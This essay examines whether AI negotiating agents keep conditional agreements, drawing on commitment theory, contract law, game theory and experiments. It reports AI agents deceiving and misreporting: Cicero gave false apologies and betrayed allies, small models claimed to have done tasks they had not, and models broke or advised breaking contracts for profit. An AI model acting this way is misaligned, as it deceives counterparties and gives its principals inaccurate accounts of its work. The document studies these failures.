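# Whether AI negotiators keep conditional agreements made in natural language, and how adherence can be verified

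## What it takes for an AI agent to make a binding conditional agreement

An AI negotiator is a software agent that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, and then acts on what it has agreed. Recent ones run on large language models, so they can agree on terms written in ordinary sentences as well as on prices and quantities. Many of the most useful terms are conditional, meaning that one side will do something if the other side does something or if some event occurs. These terms are useful only if each side can count on the other to act once the condition is met. It is still unclear whether AI negotiators can be relied on to do so and how anyone could check, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2026.

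Businesses used machines to make contracts before language models existed. They have done so in supply chains, online advertising, and energy and currency trading, mainly for routine, low-risk deals within a framework the parties set up beforehand, according to the guide that the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) published with its model law on the subject. Agents built on language models now also make payments and book services for their users, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes.

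Suppose a café and a bakery each have an AI agent negotiate for them, and the agents agree on a four-week contract. The café will pay €250 by noon every Monday. If it has paid, the bakery will deliver 100 loaves by noon on Friday. A delivery that arrives on Saturday still counts, but the café may take €50 off its next payment.

### The parts of a conditional promise

Computer scientists developed a vocabulary for such promises long before software could negotiate in English. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation among four things: a debtor; the creditor it owes; the state of affairs the debtor is to bring about; and a context group, whose norms apply and which settles disputes between the two parties. Later definitions added the condition. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and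 Goals for Planning*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor will bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, add a time window and a way for the debtor to get out of the commitment.

In the first week of the bread contract, the bakery is the debtor and the café is the creditor. The condition is a payment of €250 by Monday noon, and the promised action is a delivery of 100 loaves by Friday noon, or on Saturday with a penalty. The café can release the bakery from this promise. The café has also promised to pay every Monday. That promise is unconditional, so formally its condition is always true.

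In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh treats a commitment as a social relation that can exist whatever the parties believe or intend. He rejects earlier attempts by AI researchers to build commitments out of beliefs and intentions that several agents share. His approach is convenient for language models because one can check whether the bakery's agent kept its promise without first deciding whether the agent meant it. Singh's 1999 paper also requires an objective test of whether the debtor has delivered, but lets the parties choose what to test. "Deliver 100 loaves" and "get the café to confirm 100 loaves" are different commitments, and a bakery can satisfy either one without the other.

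### From creation to discharge or breach

When the agents accept the contract, they create the bakery's commitment. It stays conditional until the café's €250 arrives, which triggers it (the technical literature says "detaches"). The bakery discharges it by delivering a hundred loaves on Friday. If Monday noon passes without payment, the bakery's commitment for that week expires and the bakery owes nothing, while the café has violated its promise to pay. If the café has paid but no bread arrives by the end of Saturday, the bakery has violated its commitment. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives the same pattern for a shop: a quote creates the seller's commitment, payment within ten time units of the quote triggers it, and shipment within five units of the payment discharges it.

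In the scheme that Meneguzzi and colleagues use, a debtor who cancels before the trigger merely ends the commitment, but one who cancels afterwards violates it. The bakery could therefore call off the coming week on Sunday, but doing so on Tuesday, after receiving the café's money, would be a violation. Singh's version makes cancellation subject to the policies of the context group, so a marketplace could forbid the Sunday cancellation as well.

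Only the creditor (the party promised) or the group can release an agent from a promise, and current models are unreliable about this. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in scripted workplace chats in which the assistant promises a colleague to do something and somebody then cancels it. Without instructions on who may cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a direct message from a colleague who had no authority to cancel, compared with 17% when nobody cancelled. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake in 69% of runs, carrying out the promise after the person it was made to had cancelled, often after acknowledging the cancellation. A one-paragraph policy cut GPT-6.1 Sol's unauthorised releases to 1% but did not eliminate Qwen3.5-9B's errors. The tests used office chats rather than supply contracts, but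 a bakery's agent will face the same problem when a café's barista writes to cancel Friday's bread, so the contract should name the people who can release the bakery.

Some promises fail from the start because the agent has no means of keeping them. Suppose the bakery's agent adds that it will warn the café on Thursday if the oven breaks, but nothing in its set-up will run it on Thursday. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. They gave models follow-up requests such as "remind me tomorrow". With no tools and no information about their own runtime, four small open-weight models promised something they could not do, or reported as done something they had not done, in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An agent can also make a promise on behalf of someone who never agreed to it, such as a haulier.

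The two sides may also disagree about which stage they have reached because they have seen different messages. If an independent haulier delivers late, the café knows at once, but the bakery's agent may never hear of it. King and colleagues deal with this by generating extra messages that forward the missing facts. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead ties changes of status to evidence. A debtor's report of completion does not discharge the commitment until the creditor has verified it against the agreed terms, and weak evidence of completion does not by itself count as a violation.

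### Three senses of "binding"

Labeling an agreement "violated" does not by itself make anyone keep it. On Monday of the fourth week, the café has paid its last €250, but the bakery has yet to buy the flour, so something must make it deliver. People who call an agreement binding may mean any of three things. It is legally binding if the principal must answer for a breach, binding by incentive if a breach would leave the party worse off than keeping the agreement, and technically binding if nobody can carry out the act that would breach it.

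Legal liability and an incentive to comply can easily exist without each other. The bakery may be fully liable and still profit from keeping the money, since few cafés go to court over €250. A marketplace that expels cheats may deter the bakery even where no court would hear the case.

### Who answers when software agrees

Nobody can sue a program, so whether its agreement is legally binding depends on attributing its actions to a person or a company. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template that has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The accompanying guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Under Article 5, the absence of human review is not by itself a reason to deny a contract validity. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Without such a procedure, an action is attributed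 to the person who used the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome is not by itself a defence.

Suppose the bakery's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers 100 loaves for €2.50. The offer is still the bakery's. Article 8, which is optional for states that want a special rule on such cases, stops the café from relying on the offer if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the café knew, or should have known, that the bakery had not expected it. Attribution establishes only whose act the offer was, and other rules of law determine its consequences.

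A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result using ordinary negligence law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that they could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although the airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the website and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The decision suggests that a firm gains little by blaming its software, but it rested on negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract, and the chatbot had not negotiated anything.

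New legislation takes time. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, aims to give firms terms they can put into a framework contract or a marketplace's rules in the meantime.

All of this puts pressure on the bakery, but not directly on its agent. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that giving an agent legal duties of its own would not give it a reason to care about breaking them, and that compensation cannot undo every harm. A principal who expects to pay for breaches does have a reason to choose and instruct its agent carefully. How much this affects the agent's behaviour is an empirical question.

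### What talk can and cannot do

To see what a breach is worth, simplify one week of the contract so that the café sends the money and the bakery sends the bread at the same moment, neither knowing what the other has done. Give each outcome a number for each side, the café's first:

| | Bakery delivers | Bakery does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Café pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Café does not pay** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

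This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the terms used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the reward for cooperating together is 2, the temptation to cheat alone is 3, the sucker's payoff is 0 and the punishment when both cheat is 1. If the café pays, the bakery gets 3 by keeping its bread and 2 by sending it. If the café does not pay, the bakery gets 1 by keeping its bread and 0 by sending it. The bakery does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for the café, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

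Making the promise conditional does not solve this problem. If the café pays first, as in the real contract, the bakery gets 3 by keeping the bread and 2 by delivering it, so it keeps the bread. A café that foresees this expects 0 from paying and 1 from not paying, so it never pays. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) make the general point in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* that without repeated dealings, reputation or outside enforcement, keeping a contract may be irrational for each party alone even where it is rational for the two together.

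Economists call messages cheap talk when they are "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Cheap talk can work when the parties' interests align. If the café and the bakery only have to pick Thursday or Friday for deliveries, and each mainly wants to be there when the other is, saying "Friday" is enough, because the speaker has no reason to do anything else. Farrell showed that talk can bring about partial coordination even between firms that prefer different outcomes, but never complete coordination when there is any conflict. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the belief that talk generally produces efficient results and the belief that nobody should ever trust it. In the table above, however, the bakery gains by not delivering, no matter what it said beforehand. A promise between two AI negotiators starts out as this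 weaker kind of cheap talk, however carefully they word it.

The agreement therefore needs more than different wording. If the payoffs measure something like money, and the café can impose a penalty F with probability p, delivery is the better choice when 3 − pF < 2, or pF > 1. If the café can prove a breach only half the time, the penalty must be above 2. The penalty need not come from a court. In Singh's example, a marketplace such as eBay may punish a seller who fails to ship.

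Technical binding prevents a breach instead of penalizing it. A payment service could hold the café's €250 and release it when a scanner at the café's door registers the bread, so the café could not take the loaves and keep the money. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a gatekeeping program blocks any operation that lacks a machine-checked proof that it respects the contract. Such controls govern only actions carried out through software. They can withhold payment until the bread arrives, but they cannot make the bakery bake it.

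### A contract as a limit on behaviour

Whichever sense of "binding" one has in mind, somebody must be able to tell which behaviour keeps the contract. Sajja and Zimmermann, who needed a standard for scoring agents in simulated supply deals, propose a definition that works for ordinary prose. A policy is a rule that takes everything a party has seen so far and gives its next action. Let π stand for the two parties' policies taken together. Running π for four weeks produces a history τ, a complete record of payments, deliveries and accidents. The text of the contract corresponds to a test C, which gives 1 if the history satisfies the terms and 0 if it does not. The policies comply with the contract when

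P(C(τ) = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small tolerated rate of failure, 0.05 in their experiments.

The contract includes a tolerance because no bakery controls everything. Suppose the café always pays, and the bakery, doing its best, delivers by Friday noon in 97% of weeks, independently from week to week. Without the clause on late delivery, the bakery satisfies the whole contract with probability 0.97⁴, about 0.885. That is below 0.95, so the bakery cannot keep the contract to the required standard, however honest its agent is. With the clause, if the bakery delivers by Saturday in 99.5% of weeks, the probability rises to 0.995⁴, about 0.98, and the same bakery complies.

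The late-delivery clause is a contingency clause, and a contract with such clauses is a contingent contract. In the formal version, the test's requirements depend on what has already happened. The next instalment must be €250 after a Friday delivery, but €200 is enough after a Saturday delivery.

Contracts are also incomplete in two ways, which the definition distinguishes. First, a contract may be underspecified, so that many different policies comply. The agents never agreed on white or brown loaves, so either will pass. They also overlooked what happens if the fourth week's delivery, the last one, comes on Saturday. There is then no next instalment to reduce, and the contract does not settle whether the bakery owes €50 back. Second, a contract may require something that has become impossible. If a flood closes the bakery from Thursday to Sunday, no policy satisfies the test that week,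 and the terms do not cover what either agent should do instead.

A probability is also hard to observe, because compliance is a property of the policies and the café sees only a single history. A bakery that complies at ε = 0.05 can still fail in up to one contract out of twenty, and to the café that failure can look just like a decision to cheat. The definition also takes the test C as given, but someone has to turn "a delivery that arrives on Saturday" into a function with the value 0 or 1. If the bakery's agent counts bread that left the oven on Saturday and the café's agent counts bread that reached the door, they have agreed to different contracts even though the wording is the same.

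### Where the disagreements lie

Researchers propose different ways to make such agreements hold. Some would build agents that keep their word, so that the bakery's agent delivers the bread in week four even though it has already been paid. Others would use deposits, reputation or penalties so that cheating leaves an agent worse off. Advocates of technical enforcement would rather not depend on motives, and want escrow accounts and automatic checks that make a breach impossible. Others favor mutual transparency. If the café's agent could read the decision rule of the bakery's agent, it would know before paying whether the bakery's agent would deliver once paid.

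These views differ on four questions. The first is whether the two sides understand their agreement in the same way. If they don't, even an honest agent or a perfect enforcement mechanism will carry out the wrong reading. The second is whether agents break agreements by choice or because they cannot keep them. A penalty may move an agent that cheats, but it does little for one that has forgotten the promise or could never have kept it. The third is whether anyone can detect a breach and prove it to a third party, which is the p in the inequality above. Incentives and many kinds of enforcement depend on this. The fourth, on which the case for incentives also rests, is whether rewards and penalties make agreements between AI negotiators more reliable in practice when the principal pays the penalty but a language model decides whether to send the bread.

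## The case for relying on agents that keep their word

An agent firmly disposed to keep its agreements will deliver the fourth week's bread even though the café has already made its last payment. A developer can train this disposition into a model, or a principal can write it into the agent's instructions. Supporters of this approach can point to gaps in penalties and automated escrow. No penalty is large enough to deter a breach that the café has no chance of proving. A scanner that releases money from escrow can count 100 loaves, but it cannot determine whether the bread is "of the usual quality" or whether the bakery gave "reasonable notice" of a closure. An honest agent that understands English can apply such terms even when nobody is checking.

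Sajja and Zimmermann found that language-model agents in simulated supply contracts breached far less often when told not to breach first. But honesty cost the suppliers money. When they were also reminded that they would deal with the same customer again, they earned substantially less than a simple program that kept the contract for as long as its counterparty did. The bakery's owner therefore needs a reason to want an honest agent.

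### Why it can pay to follow through

The philosopher David Gauthier offered such a reason in *Morals by Agreement*. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because having it brings the highest utility one can achieve in practice. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. An opportunist may gain more from each deal, but people who recognise it as one will refuse to deal with it.

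The second step is harder to accept than the first. By week four the disposition has already won the bakery its contract, and delivering the bread now only costs money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each one seems to serve them well. Edward McClennen's answer was resolute choice, in which an agent compares whole plans, adopts one, and carries it out even when deviating would benefit it more. This may not be rational for a person who sees partway through that they would gain by stopping. That doubt matters less for software, because the bakery's owner picks the agent before the café signs and can prefer a resolute one out of self-interest.

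Sajja and Zimmermann turn this into a proof. In their game, the café first decides whether to accept a contract and honour its own side, and the bakery then complies or cheats. The payoffs are those in the earlier table, and each side gets 1 if there is no deal. If the café can see the bakery's plan, it refuses the contract when the bakery plans to cheat, leaving the bakery with 1, and accepts when the bakery plans to deliver, which earns the bakery 2. A resolute bakery therefore plans to deliver and does so, although it could get 3 by cheating once the café has paid.

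The proof requires that both sides gain from the contract, that cheating leaves the victim worse off than having no contract, and that the café knows the bakery's plan before it accepts. Small breaches fail the second requirement, and in a contract of several weeks, even a skipped delivery can be small enough to fail it. Suppose the bakery plans to deliver for three weeks and skip the fourth. The café gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 over the four weeks, compared with 4 without a deal. It would accept even if it knew the plan, so the threat of refusal does not deter the bakery from skipping the last delivery.

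### When the café cannot see the disposition

The more serious weakness is that the argument requires plans to be visible. Parfit (2001) observed that someone would do even better by appearing trustworthy while really being self-interested, since they would get the agreements and could also break them. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning they cannot always conceal their intentions while negotiating.

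A short calculation shows how much translucency the argument needs. Let the café refuse an opportunistic bakery with probability q and, by mistake, refuse an honest one with probability r. A refused bakery gets 1. The opportunist can then expect q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, and the honest bakery r + 2(1 − r) = 2 − r. Honesty pays better when

q > (1 + r)/2.

If the café never misjudges an honest bakery, it has to catch more than half of the opportunists. If it wrongly refuses a fifth of the honest ones, it has to catch more than 60%. If it cannot tell the two apart, q = r and the condition cannot hold. An honest agent still benefits the café in that case, but the opportunist earns more, so bakery owners who copy whatever earns most will stop using honest agents.

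People may reveal dishonest intentions by hesitating or blushing, but a software agent's messages need not contain any such signs. The bakery also keeps its agent's instructions on its own server, where adding a single line could make an honest agent opportunistic. Sajja and Zimmermann suggest that past conduct could substitute for translucency, or that one AI agent could simulate the other before accepting. Past conduct helps only if the bakery still runs the same model with similar instructions, and a simulation is only as accurate as the café's copy of the bakery's agent.

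### Three model agents

To measure how language models behave, Sajja and Zimmermann needed exact versions of an honest and a dishonest party. They define three agents.

The rational complier chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that satisfy the contract, assuming the other side complies too. In the bread contract, a complying bakery buys the cheapest flour the contract allows and delivers on Saturday whenever being late saves it more than €50. In the last week, there is no next payment to reduce, so it may deliver on Saturday without expecting to lose anything. A complying café pays every instalment, less any deduction the contract allows, whatever the bakery has delivered. Because the rational complier keeps only to the letter of the contract, it is a poor model of the good faith that makes an honest agent attractive when terms are vague.

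The rational exploiter ignores the contract and chooses the best response to a complier. Since the complying café will pay €1,000 over four weeks whether or not it gets bread, each loaf only adds to the bakery's costs, so an exploiting bakery bakes nothing. Similarly, an exploiting customer in the simulation pays nothing, which is its best policy if the supplier has enough money to keep producing unpaid. That policy would not work in the bread contract, because the bakery owes bread only in weeks when the café has paid.

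The rational conditional complier behaves like the complier until it observes a breach. It then switches permanently to the best response to an exploiter, which in the simulation is to stop paying or producing. A café of this type loses €250 to the exploiting bakery instead of €1,000. But it makes no allowance for accidents. An honest bakery that delivers by Saturday in 99.5% of weeks will miss one of the first three deliveries in about 1.5% of contracts, and the café will then abandon a good supplier.

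Sajja and Zimmermann prove that conditional compliance is the best plan for a resolute agent if the other side can see the plan and would lose more from retaliation than it gains by cheating. Retaliation would outweigh the gain from a breach in week one, but by the end of week four the café has nothing left to withhold, so it can neither refuse nor retaliate when the last delivery is skipped. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that repeated dealings or other institutions may have to deter such breaches.

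### Cicero's honesty

Cicero, an agent Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is the best-documented attempt to build an honest negotiator, though it predates the current models. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 anonymous games in an online league, and they describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful".

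Cicero's honesty came from the way it wrote its messages. A planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose orders for Cicero, along with preferred orders for its partner. A language model then wrote a message to fit those orders. To train it, the team labelled messages from human games with the moves they implied, using a model trained on games in which the players seemed truthful. Filters removed many generated messages that contradicted the plan, as well as messages that would lower Cicero's expected result. Experts checked unfiltered messages for 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

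According to Meta, Cicero used its plan to control its language model. The language model had much less control over the plan. Cicero recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. It could truthfully tell England that it would support an English fleet, then hear a better idea from Germany and do something else. Its earlier messages did influence its orders, through a model of how humans act after such conversations, but Bakhtin and colleagues gave this influence less weight in Cicero's own choices than in its predictions of other players. Promises about later turns were even less connected to its planning, because the moves its messages implied for those turns came from a model that imitated human players. Cicero was therefore close to the opposite of a resolute agent. It was usually sincere about its current plan, but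 it kept no record of its promises.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed the claim that Cicero was honest after reading the game transcripts. They argued that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then upheld, and they found cases where Cicero failed each requirement. Playing France, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Replanning could explain that exchange, but it is a worse explanation for another, in which Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded it, and then told Germany it was ready. The promise to England was conditional, and Cicero's plans were lists of orders that could not represent an "if", so there may have been little in the plan to check the promise against. Park and colleagues give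 striking examples but do not report how often such cases occurred.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often players broke commitments in 24 new games between Cicero and people. Software translated messages into moves and recorded a broken commitment whenever a player's final orders left out a move they had promised. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. These are shares of all messages, many of which contained no promise, and only about half of the breaches the software flagged were real. The software also could not detect the betrayal of an alliance when no specific move had been promised, as in some of the worst cases in Park's transcripts. Cicero may well have kept its promises of specific moves more often than people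 did and still have betrayed its allies.

The same games suggest that honesty may not earn trust. Cicero broke fewer specific promises than the human players did, but they suspected it of lying more often. They knew that a bot was taking part, and they marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They caught only five of the 45 lies that they told each other. They admitted to telling Cicero 273 lies, though they also sent it more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero more because they believed it did not hold grudges.

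*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, on how it could mislead people without lying about its plans. Once Cicero had decided to attack a partner, it drafted messages that were honest about the attack, and the filter for strategic value rejected them all, so Cicero said nothing. In the next phase it would often apologise for not having seen the partner's message in time, probably because human players say this after a silence, and the partner would often forgive it. The excuse was a lie about the past, which tying messages to planned moves does not prevent.

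A bakery's agent built this way might send the café no message on Thursday, then apologize on Saturday. A ban on false statements about its plans would not require it to warn the café, so the café would need a separate promise to give notice.

### Perform or pay

Even a perfectly reliable agent needs to know what keeping a contract requires. Suppose that in week two, after the café has paid, a hotel offers the bakery €400 for Friday's loaves. The café can buy the same bread elsewhere for €300. If the bakery sells to the hotel and gives the café €300, the café still gets its bread for the €250 it agreed to pay, and the bakery is €100 better off than if it had delivered. Lawyers call this an efficient breach. The €300 is the café's expectation damages, the sum that leaves it as well off as delivery would have.

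Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it. Richard Posner called a contract "an option to perform or pay" and denied that a breach is wrongful. Seana Shiffrin objects that deliberately breaking a contract usurps the other party's autonomy in a way that money cannot repair. If the bakery's agent sells to the hotel and compensates the café, it has done nothing wrong on Posner's view, but on Shiffrin's it has broken its word.

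Language models disagree about this as much as lawyers do. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five leading models of the time. They asked whether a party should break its contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and damages would fully compensate the other side. In some versions the contract fixed the damages in advance, in what is called a liquidated-damages clause, and in some the prompt told the model to act as the client's attorney. Rizner gives these results in a summary of the same title:

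| Model | Advised breach at baseline | Effect of a damages clause | Effect of acting as attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | no room to rise | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | +19.3 points | −21.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +18.1 points | +24.4 points |

All five models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so the differences between them probably reflect their norms. A liquidated-damages clause made the models advise breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found a similar effect in people, who seem to treat a stated price for breach as permission to breach. The bread contract's €50 deduction for lateness could similarly make a bakery's agent more willing to deliver late, although the café meant it as a deterrent.

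The study tested what models advise when the other side gets full compensation, and those models are more than a year old. A model that advises against breach may behave differently when it is running the business. Claude Opus 5 is a later model from the same family as the one most reluctant to advise breach. In Sajja and Zimmermann's games, where the customer got no damages, it broke the contract first 42% of the time when it played a supplier told to maximise its payoff.

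Rizner and Krzus suggest that parties who expect to rely on AI advice name a "model of record" in the contract and that practitioners disclose their models and prompts. Disclosing prompts is essential because telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as an attorney raised its rate from 3.9% to about 28%. More simply, the café and the bakery could state in their contract whether paying damages counts as keeping it.

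## The case for making breach unprofitable

If the bakery's owner cares only about money, its agent will deliver in week four only if delivering pays better than keeping the bread. Supporters of incentives want to arrange every agreement so that keeping it pays better than breaking it. Then the café does not need to judge the agent's character, and the bakery's owner gains nothing by switching to a less scrupulous agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *CoopEval* benchmark tests language models in social dilemmas, prefer this approach to training or prompting models to be cooperative. Those methods depend on well-meaning developers and users, and agents that learn to do well in one-off dilemmas tend to learn to cheat.

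On this view, a promise achieves nothing by itself because it doesn't change the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues point out that two other devices fail for the same reason. One side could publicly commit to its move first, but a bakery that is certain to be paid still does better by keeping the bread. A trusted adviser could recommend cooperation to both sides, but each would do better by ignoring the advice.

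### A payment from the side that cheats

The most direct remedy is a side payment, a transfer between the parties that depends on what each one did. In the one-week game from earlier, both sides get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that whoever cheats must pay the other side an amount t.

If the café pays for its bread, the bakery gets 2 by delivering and 3 − t by not delivering, so it should deliver when t > 1. If the café does not pay, the bakery gets t by delivering, because the café owes it compensation. By not delivering it gets 1, since each side then owes the other t and the two payments cancel. Again it should deliver when t > 1. The café faces the same numbers. Once t exceeds 1, cooperating is therefore each side's best move whatever the other does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. With t = 1.5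 the table becomes:

| | Bakery delivers | Bakery does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Café pays** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Café does not pay** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A fine of the same size, paid to a court, would deter the bakery equally well, but the transfer also protects the café. If the café pays and gets no bread, it now ends up with 1.5, compared with 1 if it had never made the deal, so it can afford to pay first. If both sides understand the table, neither has to pay the 1.5.

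Both sides have to accept such a scheme before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each party can promise them on its own. The calculation also assumes that what one side gives up is worth as much to the other, which is reasonable for money but not for, say, an heirloom.

### The value of future business

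The café and the bakery may not need a transfer if they expect to keep trading. Suppose that after each week they trade again with probability δ, and that a single breach ends cooperation for good, so that both sides cheat from then on and get 1 a week. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger. A bakery that always delivers can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A bakery that cheats now gets 3 this week and 1 in every later week, so it can expect 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Delivering is at least as good when

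2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. When δ = 1/2, the parties expect two weeks of trade, including the present one. Cheating gains the bakery 1 immediately and loses it 1 in each later week, so one expected later week is just enough to deter cheating.

It is essential that neither side knows which week will be the last. The bread contract ends in week four, and with no chance of renewal, a selfish bakery would cheat then. A café that foresees this will not pay in week four, so the bakery has nothing to lose by cheating in week three, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. To prevent this, both sides must think a renewal reasonably likely. In week four, δ is the probability that the café will order again.

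Ending cooperation for good is harsher than necessary. With δ = 0.8, the value that Tewolde and colleagues used in their main experiments, a two-week suspension costs a cheating bakery 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 in expectation, more than the 1 it gained. A one-week suspension costs only 0.8 and would not deter the bakery. The café could therefore forgive after two weeks, so it would not permanently lose an honest supplier because a van broke down.

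### Reputation and mediators

A bakery that sells to a different café each week has no repeat business to lose. But if every café can see its record and refuses to pay a bakery that has cheated, a bakery that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later week, so the condition on δ is the same as before.

Punishing a cheat looks like cheating. Suppose a café refuses to pay a bakery with a bad record. The next bakery to deal with that café sees a missed payment and may refuse to deliver. To prevent this, the record has to include whom the café was dealing with and how that bakery had behaved before. Tewolde and colleagues call this fuller record Reputation+ and use a rule known as standing. Everyone begins in good standing, and a party loses it only by cheating a partner who is also in good standing. Each party then cooperates only with partners in good standing.

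A mediator can make breach unprofitable without relying on a record or on future dealings. It is a third party that acts for those who delegate to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. For example, the rule could be that if both sides delegate, the mediator sends the money and the bread, and if only one side delegates, the mediator cheats on that side's behalf. If the café delegates, the bakery gets 2 by delegating too. If the bakery acts for itself instead, the mediator withholds the café's money, and the bakery gets 1 by keeping its bread or 0 by sending it, so it does better to delegate.

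Delegating is also safe for the bakery. If the café does not delegate, the mediator withholds the bakery's bread, which is what a selfish bakery would have done anyway. The bakery therefore doesn't have to trust the café, but it does have to trust the mediator, and the mediator has to control the goods. Navigation software can route the cars of drivers who follow it, but a mediator for the bread contract would need authority over the café's bank account and the bakery's van.

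### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem that covers repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts with side payments. The theorem uses the standard concept of a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can gain by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. It also uses the standard concept of a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires this to hold from every point the game could reach, including after a breach. This requirement rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

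The theorem applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. With mediation or contracts, the players can get the preferred outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition or Reputation+ if the probability of continuing is high enough. In the bread game, the Nash equilibrium is mutual cheating and the preferred outcome is mutual cooperation.

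Throughout the proof, players follow the same kind of plan, in which they do their part in the preferred outcome and fall back on the Nash equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. For contracts, each player proposes a transfer large enough to make cooperation dominant, votes only for that proposal, and cheats if the group does not adopt it. For the simpler form of reputation, which leaves out how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. The cafés' threat to punish still deters cheating, but a café might not want to carry it out.

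The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under all four mechanisms, but it is not guaranteed, because mutual cheating remains an equilibrium under each. If the café will reject every contract and never pay, the bakery gains nothing by signing or delivering. Cooperation therefore requires each party to expect it of the other. In the benchmark, language models cooperated far more often under some mechanisms than under others.

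### Contracts with a price for leaving

A penalty large enough to prevent every breach also prevents efficient ones, such as the bakery's sale to the hotel in the previous section. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, designed a contract for automated negotiators that allows efficient breaches. It sets a withdrawal price for each side in advance, and either side can leave at any time, for any reason, by paying its price to the other.

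Suppose the hotel again offers €400 and replacement bread again costs €300, but this time the café has agreed to pay its €250 on delivery. The withdrawal price is €100. If the bakery withdraws, it takes €400 from the hotel and pays the café €100, so it keeps €300, €50 more than the café would have paid. The café spends €300 on other bread but receives €100, so its bread costs €200 overall. Any withdrawal price between €50 and €150 would leave both sides better off. Below €50 the café loses money when the bakery withdraws, and above €150 the bakery turns the hotel down.

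The alternative is a contingency clause for each event that might matter, but Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons not to rely on such clauses. First, the people an agent represents often do not know what could happen, and programming what they do know into the agent may be laborious. Second, the number of clauses grows rapidly when combinations of events matter. Third, sometimes only one side can observe the event. If the contract excuses the bakery when its oven breaks, the bakery can claim its oven broke whenever a hotel calls. With a withdrawal price, nobody needs to inspect the oven, because the bakery pays the same amount whatever its reason.

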